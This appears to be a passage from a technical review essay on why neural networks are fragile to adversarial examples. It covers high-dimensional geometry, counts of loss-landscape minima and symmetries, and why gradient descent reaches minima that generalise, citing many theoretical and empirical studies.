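In 500 dimensions, a point's squared coordinates still add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 in size. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. A cap that covers 1% of the surface includes every point whose north coordinate is above 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.104, so its edge is within 6 degrees of the equator. A typical point is then about 0.1 from an error, and 99% of points are within 0.21 of one, although two random points are usually about 1.41 apart. In 50,000 dimensions, the typical distance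 to an error falls to about 0.01.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that isn't too small. The cap is also the best case for the classifier, because it has the largest average distance from a random point of any error set of its size on the sphere.

A related theorem by Shafahi and colleagues applies even to classifiers that make no mistakes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives its formula. Suppose images fill a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and each of ten classes is spread evenly over a tenth of it. If a classifier assigns less than half the cube to a class, then at least 93% of the points in that class are either mislabelled or within an l2 distance of 1 of a point the classifier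 labels differently. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a distance of 1 is a typical change of only 0.018 per value.

But when a perfect classifier changes its label, the correct label has changed too. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give an example of this in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, where the two classes are the northern and southern hemispheres and most points lie close to the equator. A small push across the equator changes a point's correct class, whereas a slightly perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Results about classifiers that make some mistakes are therefore more relevant to adversarial examples.

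### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem with an artificial dataset. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. They searched for errors only on each starting point's sphere, so the correct label never changed and the search never left the data manifold. The dimpled manifold model therefore cannot explain the errors they found.

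They proved that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, that number is 2.33, which gives the 0.104 calculated above. The bound holds for every classifier, however it was made.

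Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training set sizes. The largest network had eight hidden layers and 29 million weights. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum the bound allows. On these data, the error rate largely determined how fragile a network was, and the architecture hardly mattered.

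One of their networks, with two hidden layers, made no errors on 20 million new points after training on 50 million. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. But geometry does not fully account for this network's fragility, because training left the errors closer than they had to be. An error rate of one in 10 million would allow an average distance of about 0.23, and a lower rate would allow a greater one.

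A simpler network shows how that can happen. Its neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere if

α_1 z_1² + α_2 z_2² + … + α_500 z_500² < 1

The network makes no mistakes if every α is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Suppose instead that half of them are 0.4 and half are 1.2. A typical point has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network's error rate is below one in a trillion. But an attacker can fool it by moving a typical point on the inner sphere a distance of only about 0.26, so that three quarters of its squared length is in the coordinates where α is 1.2.

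When Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network on a million points, most of its α values ended up outside the safe range, although the network made no errors on 20 million test points. With an unlimited supply of new training points, the same architecture reached a perfect solution. When they started one run from a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss but created adversarial examples within about 1,000 steps. The number of dimensions was the same in all these runs, so it cannot explain why only some of the networks were fragile.

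### Networks that have learned nothing

In other theorems, fragility comes from the network instead of the data. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed input x of d numbers, a change of length ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, very probably flips the sign of the network's score. An attacker can find this change by following the gradient of the score with respect to the input.

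A single linear neuron shows how high-dimensional geometry can cause fragility without learning. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, so that its length is 100, and the neuron's random weight vector has length 1. The products of weights and inputs mostly cancel, leaving a score of about 1 in size. Moving the input along the weight vector changes the score by 1 per unit of distance, because the contributions from each number add up instead of cancelling. Moving the input by about 1% of its length is therefore enough to flip the score's sign.

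*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one step of about this length is enough to find an adversarial example, even if the hidden layer is much wider than the input. Random two-layer networks are almost linear over distances much shorter than the input vector, so the gradient at the starting point closely approximates how the output changes over the whole step. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' proposal that near-linearity makes networks fragile.

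Later papers extended the result. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the limit on width. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves a version for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image.

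A network with random weights can be fragile, but it cannot generalise, because its weights have nothing to do with the labels. Fragility therefore does not require whatever makes trained networks accurate, whether that is a dominant minimum or useful but non-robust features. It does not require unfavourable data either. Daniely and Schacham stress that their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

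The random-network theorems do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Bubeck and colleagues note that in a random ReLU network, a step in one fixed direction works as an attack on different inputs. This direction is the sum of the hidden neurons' incoming weights, each multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. Two networks with independent random weights would have nearly perpendicular directions, so an attack on one should affect the other little more than random noise does. If trained networks share weaknesses, those weaknesses must come from the data or the training.

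It is also unclear how much of this holds after training. Montanari and Wu describe their random networks as networks at initialisation, before training. Almost no random choice of weights classifies photographs correctly, so a trained network is not a typical random one, and a theorem about most random networks need not apply to it. Training can also change the size of the score relative to its gradient, which roughly determines how far an input is from the boundary.

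In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. For most images, they found an adversarial example a few units away. This is roughly the distance the theory suggests, but another cause, such as feature averaging, could also produce it.

### Why random noise rarely finds the errors

Geometry gives a better explanation of why networks tolerate random noise much larger than the changes that an attacker needs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, considered an input at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. If the noise is a random point in a ball of radius δ around the input, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

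½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For an image with 3,072 pixel values, if δ is five times ε, this is less than one in 10²⁷. As with the clustered data, very little of the noise points towards the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues also built a model that combines accuracy, tolerance of noise and fragility. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. With ε = 0.05, the centres are a twentieth of a ball's width apart, but in 10,000 dimensions nearly all of each ball's volume lies outside the other. If the points are spread evenly through the balls, the classifier mislabels at most about two in a million. Most points are about 0.05 from the boundary, so moving them slightly farther than that towards it changes their predicted label.

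In this model, the data guarantee that the classifier is fragile, even though it hasn't learned anything. Moving every point in one class by 0.1 turns that class into an exact copy of the other, so no classifier could be robust to changes of that size. People can still recognise perturbed photographs, which suggests that the perturbations don't turn one class of photograph into a copy of another.

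Sutton and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. With perturbations up to five times as long as the adversarial one, at least one caused a misclassification for only 2.6% of the images in the median pair of classes. With perturbations up to ten times as long, the figure was 41%.

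The contrast between noise and attacks is real, but the formula for a flat boundary greatly overstates it. For noise ten times as long as the attack, the formula predicts that at most 0.02% of images would be misclassified in at least one of 2,000 attempts. Either the boundaries near these images are far from flat, or the attacks missed errors that were much closer.

### The same volume of errors at different distances

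The main objection to the geometric view is that the volume of the errors does not determine how far they are from a typical point. In a square with sides of length 1, errors covering 1% of the area could form a single patch with sides of 0.1, or an even grid of 10,000 patches with sides of 0.001. If the single patch is in the middle of the square, most points are more than 0.2 from it, whereas every point is within about 0.007 of a patch in the grid.

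Gathering the errors into one region helps much less on an evenly covered sphere with many dimensions, because even a cap is close to most points. Real images are not spread so evenly. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with MNIST by constructing a set of errors on one side of a flat boundary, along a direction in which the images vary a lot. This set contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away on average. A second set, along a direction in which the images hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of them but was 0.084 away on average, almost 80 times closer. A convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to its errors of 1.3, about a fifth of the distance to the first set.

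Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, looked for a set that contained about 5% of CIFAR-10 images and that as few other images as possible could reach with a change of up to 8/255 per pixel. An earlier method, from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), had found a set for which 18.1% of images were inside or within reach. Prescott and colleagues reduced this to 6.3%.

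A classifier that was wrong only on their set would therefore have a robust accuracy of nearly 94%. Ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy at this perturbation size, and concentration of measure cannot explain the gap.

Prescott and colleagues did not show that a network could learn such a classifier. Their method also ignores the labels, although real classifiers may make more errors on ambiguous images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for estimating how robust a classifier can be, so the practical limit may be well below 94%.

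The number of dimensions may still matter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image collections at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They first checked whether image classes are spread out enough for the theorem about the cube to apply. At 32 by 32 pixels, a box around all the images of an average class in one collection filled only about 10^(−1,067) of the cube, which is too little for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

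Attacks nevertheless needed smaller changes to each pixel at higher resolutions. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20. But the number of pixels rose by a factor of 39, so the total l2 length of the change, which is the ordinary distance between the original and altered images, grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

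### When fewer errors are also farther away

On the concentric spheres, geometry does connect generalisation with fragility. Because the trained networks were already close to the bound, Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce their test error. But even large reductions in error bring small gains in robustness. To double the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error from its value at a 1% error rate, a classifier would need an error rate of about one in 600,000. This could explain why networks remain fragile even when they generalise very well.

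On this reading, fragility comes from the mistakes that remain after training, so better generalisation should make a network less fragile. This differs from the claim that the mechanism behind a network's accuracy also makes it fragile. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that error and fragility are as closely linked for real images, since adversarial training had already made image classifiers more robust without reducing their test error.

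## How many minima theory allows

BenShmuel's explanation of shared weaknesses holds only if training on natural data has a single global minimum. We can test much of this claim with mathematics alone, and the answer depends on whether we count minima as weight settings or as functions.

### Why the weights are never unique

Suppose a network's training loss has exactly one global minimum. Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer does not change the loss, so the swapped weights are also a global minimum. Since there is only one, the swap must leave the weights unchanged, so the two neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights. This holds for every pair, so all the neurons in a layer are identical and together can do no more than one neuron. A network with one hidden layer of this kind cannot even separate the four points of the XOR pattern.

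In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten would also have to leave a unique minimum unchanged, which is possible only if all the weights are zero. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removes this rescaling symmetry, but it can also make the all-zero network, which has learned nothing, the only minimum. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, proved that this happens in wide two-layer ReLU networks if the penalty shrinks more slowly, as the width grows, than the factor that scales the network's output. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent then drove the weights to zero, but the optimiser AdamW did not.

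A useful network has many copies of each minimum. A layer of r different neurons has r! = r × (r − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orderings, or about 10^1166 for 512 neurons. The numbers for separate layers multiply. In a ReLU network without weight decay, every hidden neuron also has a free scaling factor, so each copy belongs to a continuous family.

A network that can classify all its training data correctly has no finite minimum under the logistic loss, so theorems about minima usually assume weight decay or a loss that reaches zero at an exact fit, such as squared error. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) proves that weight decay restores a minimum for networks of any width with one input and a skip connection, if the label switches at least twice as the input increases.

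These copies are consistent with a theory of shared weaknesses, because they all compute the same function and so have the same adversarial examples. The theory is in doubt only if minima can compute different functions.

### One spare neuron joins the copies

The copies may also be connected. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) considered the smallest network that can reach zero loss, assuming that its solution is unique up to reordering of the neurons. If this network has one hidden layer of r neurons, it has r! isolated minima. They proved that adding one neuron joins these minima into a single connected set. In deeper networks, one extra neuron per hidden layer is enough.

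Suppose that the smallest network needs two neurons, A and B, and we give it a third. There are two ways to keep the loss at zero:

- The third neuron is idle. Its outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weights can be anything. A, B and the idle neuron can occupy the three positions in 3! = 6 orders.
- The third neuron duplicates A or B. The two duplicates have the same incoming weights and share the original outgoing weight in any proportion. There are three orders with two As and three with two Bs, which makes another 6.

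The set of solutions therefore consists of 12 flat pieces. We can move through all of them without raising the loss, in the following order, where a dash marks the idle neuron: AB–, ABB, A–B, AAB, –AB, BAB, BA–, BAA, B–A, BBA, –BA, ABA, and back to AB–. To get from AB– to A–B, for example, we first change the idle neuron's incoming weights until they match B's. We then move B's outgoing weight from the second neuron to the third, which leaves the second neuron idle. With three needed neurons and one spare, there are 24 pieces with an idle neuron and 36 with a duplicate, or 60 in total.

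The network computes the same function everywhere on this walk, so the number of separate valleys in the loss landscape is a poor guide to how many different solutions there are. Şimşek and colleagues excluded ReLU from the analysis because of its extra rescaling symmetry. Their proof that the set contains every zero-loss solution applies only to certain activation functions and to training data that cover the whole input space, and a finite training set can allow many more solutions.

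### Same training outputs, different functions

In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) counted the dimensions of the set of weights that fit a training set exactly. Each training example adds one equation requiring the network's output to equal the label. Each equation typically reduces the dimension by one, just as one equation in three-dimensional space leaves a surface and two leave a curve. With n weights and d examples, where n > d, this set of weights therefore typically has n − d dimensions.

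The word "typically" is needed because the result fails for some labels. For example, a network with two weights and output w_1w_2x can be trained on the single input x = 1. If the label is 1, the zero-loss set is the curve w_1w_2 = 1, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. If the label is 0, the set is two crossing lines, which do not form a smooth curve where they meet. Changing the label to 0.01 removes the crossing, and Cooper's theorem allows arbitrarily small changes of this kind.

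The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, and the zero-loss set could in principle be empty. Cooper proved that, for activation functions such as a smoothed ReLU, the set is not empty if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. According to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), real networks are usually narrower than that but probably still have zero-loss solutions.

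A network with ten outputs has to satisfy ten equations per example. If the count carried over to the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, its 1,649,402 weights would have to satisfy 500,000 equations, leaving a zero-loss set of 1,149,402 dimensions. Classifying the images correctly is an even weaker requirement, because the correct class only needs to have the highest score, and it will still have the highest score after any sufficiently small change to the weights.

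Most of these dimensions cannot come from symmetries. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that, for nearly every ReLU architecture, the set of functions the network can compute has one dimension for each weight and bias, minus one for each hidden neuron. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and one output has 402,433 weights and biases. Fitting 10,000 examples leaves roughly 392,433 dimensions, and rescaling accounts for only 512 of them. Where rescaling is the only continuous symmetry, moving along the other 391,921 or so changes the function but not its output on any training example.

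Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, showed that even weight decay does not always remove this freedom. They proved that, in sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay and a loss such as the squared error, all global minima give the same outputs on the training data, but these minima can still give different outputs on other inputs.

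One of their examples has only two training points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with a target value of 1. A network can reach the lowest possible loss either with one neuron that gives the same output for every x or with two neurons that each respond mainly to one side. With the penalty they used, both networks give 0.95 at the training points. The first gives 0.95 everywhere else too, but the second gives about 0.48 at x = 0 and about 4.4 at x = 10. With three neurons, a network can mix the two solutions in any proportion, so a path of equally good networks connects the two functions.

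In general, Kim and colleagues found that these networks have finitely many global minima at the smallest width they consider. As the width grows, the minima begin to join up, forming a single connected set once neurons outnumber training examples. But as the example shows, networks in one connected set of global minima can compute different functions, and so can have different weaknesses.

### When the best function is unique

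The clearest case of a unique best function is the linear network, whose neurons apply no activation function. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) studied linear networks with one hidden layer and the squared error. If B is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and A the matrix out of it, the network computes AB. For any invertible matrix C, AC and C⁻¹B give the same product, so the weights are never unique. But they proved that, under mild conditions on the data, only one product AB minimises the loss.

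The best network projects the ordinary least-squares prediction onto the p directions in which it varies most, where p is the number of hidden neurons. Choosing any other set of p principal directions gives a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some small change still lowers the loss. With ten outputs and three hidden neurons, there are 120 ways to choose three directions, and only one of them gives a minimum. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that linear networks of any depth and width have no local minima worse than the global one.

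This is close to the situation BenShmuel describes, since every successful training run ends with the same function and therefore the same weaknesses. It also fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks share weaknesses because they resemble the same linear classifier. But the proof requires training inputs that vary in every direction of the input space, so it does not rule out different weaknesses in directions perpendicular to a flat data manifold.

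A very simple ReLU network has the same property. Eshima and Yamada considered networks with one input and no biases, which can compute only one straight line through the origin for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. Training data with both positive and negative inputs determine the two best slopes, so the best function is unique. But if the number of neurons, m, is large enough, the weights that compute this function form a set with 2m − 2 dimensions, or m − 2 with weight decay.

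For other two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, the best function may be unique for nearly all datasets. The two-point example depends on an exact tie between two solutions, and Kim and colleagues conjecture that a dataset drawn at random would almost never have several best functions. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) gives conditions under which the solution is unique up to reordering neurons and splitting one neuron into several. This is the best theoretical support for BenShmuel's step from data without ties to a single best solution. However, the conjecture is unproven, and it concerns the solution with the smallest weights, which need not have the largest φ. In a five-point example that Kim and colleagues constructed, gradient descent learned several different, equally good functions.

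BenShmuel's condition that a dataset not be symmetrical concerns the data, whereas neuron swaps are symmetries of the weights and exist for every dataset. Swapping neurons never changes the function a network computes, but a symmetry of the data can produce minima with different functions. Take the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) with opposite labels. Exchanging the two input coordinates leaves both points unchanged, so if one network fits them, exchanging the two incoming weights of each of its neurons gives a second network with the same loss. If the first network uses only the first coordinate, the second uses only the second coordinate, and an attack that changes only the first coordinate can fool the first network but not the second.

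Real images probably lack exact symmetries of this kind, but a network with many more weights than training examples can still fit those examples with many different settings of its weights.

### From the function back to the weights

The weights of two networks that compute the same function might differ by more than reordering and rescaling. A weight setting is identifiable if the function determines it up to those two symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of identifiable settings.

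Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out exactly which typical settings are identifiable in networks with two hidden layers, if the first has no more neurons than there are inputs. A setting is not identifiable, for example, if a neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. The neuron never receives negative inputs, so it never switches on, and small changes to its weights have no effect. The paper's bounds imply that between 62% and 82% of all weight settings are identifiable when both hidden layers have three neurons, and between 99.0% and 99.5% when both have ten.

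In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated from experiments on networks with random weights that the chance of having no further symmetries falls towards zero as depth increases, but rises towards one as the width and the number of inputs increase together. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) explains that ReLU networks, unlike tanh networks, can have symmetries that involve three or more layers at once.

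If the weights of two trained networks still differ after we match their neurons and scales, and either set of weights is identifiable, the networks must compute different functions, though perhaps only on inputs that no camera would produce. Identifiability assumes that we know the function's value at every input. A network's outputs on a training set smaller than the number of weights give too few equations to recover the weights.

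### Minima that are worse than the best

BenShmuel also claims that training is unlikely to end at inferior minima. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found a simple problem in which it often does. A "teacher" network adds up the outputs of k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are at right angles to each other. A "student" network of the same form is trained to match it, and the loss is the squared error averaged over a normal distribution of inputs. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes. The table shows how often it ended at a spurious minimum, meaning one that is not global.

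| Teacher neurons | Student has the same number | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

Safran and Shamir used exact computer arithmetic to prove that a true minimum lay within a tiny distance of the points where gradient descent had stopped. They needed a proof because a run that appears stuck may only be moving very slowly. With six neurons, the loss there was about 0.025, roughly 2.5% of the loss from always predicting the teacher's average output. Five of the student's neurons each nearly matched a different teacher neuron but also pointed slightly towards the sixth teacher neuron. The student's remaining neuron pointed partly away from that sixth teacher neuron. Small changes to the weights at this minimum don't lower the loss, even though a better solution exists.

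The form of these minima comes from a symmetry of the weights and the data together. Relabelling the teacher's directions and the student's neurons in the same way changes neither the problem nor the perfect solution. The spurious minimum with six neurons stays the same only if the relabelling is confined to the five directions that the student has copied. In *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, Arjevani and Field (2019) described this pattern, in which spurious minima keep much of the symmetry of the perfect solution. In *Ubiquitous Symmetry at Critical Points Across Diverse Optimization Landscapes*, Schneider (2025) reports that every critical point found so far in these networks has some symmetry. Natural images do not have such a tidy structure, so the percentages in the table may not apply to them.

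The benefit of extra neurons probably carries over, at least in part. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that the loss landscape of a wide network contains the critical points of every narrower one, but that a local minimum of the narrow network can become a saddle point in the wide one, because the extra weights add directions in which the loss decreases. Şimşek and colleagues saw the same effect with a teacher network of four neurons. Student networks with five neurons reached a global minimum in only some of 50 runs, while those with 45 did so consistently.

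Extra width therefore supports BenShmuel's claim that inferior minima rarely attract training, but it weakens the claim that the best solution is unique. The two claims are compatible in the teacher problem because the loss there covers every possible input. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that a student with exactly k neurons has k! isolated global minima and that a wider student has infinitely many, all of which compute the teacher's function. With a finite training set, the extra weights that help gradient descent avoid bad minima also let the network fit the examples with many different functions, only some of which generalise. Counting minima therefore cannot explain why training usually ends at one that generalises.

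## Why training reaches minima that generalise

Some global minima are useless on new data, but ordinary training almost never reaches them. To find out why, researchers first had to produce such minima in real networks and compare them with ones that generalise.

### Global minima that generalise badly

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, found minima that generalise badly by adding an "attack set" of deliberately mislabelled images to the training data. A network with enough weights can fit both sets, so it classifies every original training image correctly but also learns to get other images wrong. In one experiment, they trained a network with 3,781 weights on 512 MNIST images and used the remaining training images, wrongly labelled, as the attack set. By varying the size and influence of the attack set, they produced networks with about 100%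 training accuracy and very different test accuracies, some no better than guessing. Without an attack set, test accuracy never varied this much. For example, when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from four kinds of random start, the average test accuracy for each kind was between 79% and 85%.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used a similar method on photographs of house numbers. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from the same starting weights, one normally and one with a loss that also rewarded wrong answers on extra images. Both fitted 100% of the training images, but the normally trained network classified 97.1% of test images correctly and the other only 28.2%.

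They also showed that bad minima lie close to the path that training takes. On a small two-class problem, they paused ordinary training every ten epochs and searched from there with the altered loss. Each search found a nearby minimum with almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53% (guessing gives 50%). Ordinary training didn't end at any of these minima and reached 98.5% test accuracy.

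In both of those studies, the loss itself pushed the network towards wrong answers. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, changed only the starting point of training. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random 10% of the pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. After a network had learned these labels, they trained it on the original images with the correct labels. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case shown.

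| Training on the correct labels | From a random start | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Momentum makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps. Without any of the three additions, training moved the weights away from their bad start by only about 0.21 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 from a random start. Liu and colleagues describe this as doing just enough to repair a bad model.

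Measures such as weight decay improve generalisation but are not its main source, since plain gradient descent reached 84.8% from a random start without them. The paper's conclusion that these measures matter much more than researchers had thought holds for a network with a bad start.

Liu and colleagues also attacked ResNet50 networks by changing every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Networks at bad minima were easier to fool than networks trained by plain gradient descent from random starts. This is a problem for a common-cause theory, because if whatever leads training to good minima also made networks fragile, networks at bad minima should be harder to fool.

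### The volume hypothesis

Wu and colleagues first tested whether the randomness of stochastic gradient descent steers training away from bad minima. When they removed that randomness by using all 10,000 training images at every step, test accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points across three networks, far too little to explain the difference between good and bad minima.

They proposed instead that gradient descent is much more likely to reach good minima. Every minimum has a set of starting weights from which gradient descent leads to it. If the sets that lead to good minima fill almost all of weight space, a random start will almost certainly fall in one of them. Researchers now use the name "volume hypothesis" for the general idea that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise fill far more of weight space than those that don't.

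The number of weights makes this plausible. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains, a minimum that is twice as flat along each of N weights occupies 2^N times the volume. Huang and colleagues estimated volumes for the house-number networks by measuring how far they could move from a minimum, in 3,000 random directions, before the loss exceeded 0.1. The regions around good minima had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around bad ones. A small difference in width is enough to produce this ratio. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-10, a region 9% wider in every direction has more than 10^10,000 times the volume.

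The same arithmetic makes the estimate unreliable. The volume depends on the average of r^n, where r is the distance to the edge in a random direction and n is the number of weights. With 269,722 weights, a direction in which r is 1% larger contributes about 10^1,165 times as much to the average. The true volume may therefore depend almost entirely on rare directions that a sample of 3,000 misses.

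Comparing individual minima cannot settle the question, because many small bad regions could together take up more volume than a few large good ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* makes the related point that, because the hypothesis concerns total volume, there may be very flat minima that training never finds.

### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis with a "guess and check" method. They redraw every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The method uses no gradients, so any success on new data must come from the architecture, the range of weights and the training examples.

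Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets, because a classifier that labels inputs at random fits 16 examples from two classes once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network, a small convolutional LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, could fit such a training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. The guessed networks were nevertheless about as accurate on test images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

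In that comparison, Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights and included only networks with similar training losses. In the slides for a talk titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledges that gradient descent would otherwise do much better, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that the comparison also put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues started training with unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large scores, so as soon as a network classifies the training examples correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny and training almost stops. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes none of a ReLU network's classifications.

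Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with gradient descent and 2,000 with guess and check, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. They also trained guessed networks further with gradient descent, which improved test accuracy in almost all cases, although the networks already fitted the training data.

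On this task, therefore, the networks that generalise best occupy a small part of the volume that fits the data, and gradient descent finds them. But random sampling still did far better than chance, achieving about 33 of the 46 percentage points by which gradient descent beat a coin toss. Architecture also matters a great deal when the training algorithm stays the same. Huang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train a linear model with 298,369 weights on pixel values and their products. It fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but got only 49% of test images right, compared with 92% for a ResNet-18 with slightly fewer weights.

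### Width, depth and more data

If volume explains why large networks generalise, guess and check should keep working as networks grow. When Peleg and Hein widened their networks, gradient descent improved, while guess and check stayed roughly the same. The probability that a random network fitted the training data did not change. When they added layers, guess and check got worse, and gradient descent either got worse or stayed the same. They attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture, but only for training sets this small.

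Alexander et al. (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the question mathematically for matrix factorisation, where the network is a product of matrices and the task is to recover a hidden matrix from incomplete information. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as these networks become wider and better as they become deeper.

For example, suppose the top row of a hidden matrix is (1, 2) and the bottom row is (2, ?). If the matrix is rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other, the missing number is 4. Guess and check draws random matrices, multiplies them and keeps the product if it matches the three known numbers.

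In a very wide network, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries are nearly independent and normally distributed. Matching three of them therefore gives almost no information about the fourth. Alexander et al. proved that guess and check is no better than a guess that ignores the training data, apart from a difference of order 1/√k, where k is the width. Gradient descent can still generalise in this setting, which they describe as the first where guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

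A product of many random matrices, by contrast, stretches one direction far more than the others, so its rows become nearly proportional. A product that matches the three known entries will therefore usually have a fourth entry close to 4. The probability that guess and check fails to generalise is at most of order 1/d, where d is the number of layers.

The result for depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found. This is probably because depth favours low-rank solutions. That helps when the hidden matrix has low rank, but it does not necessarily help a network classify birds and ships when trained on only a few images. Volume can favour generalisation in one architecture and task but not in another.

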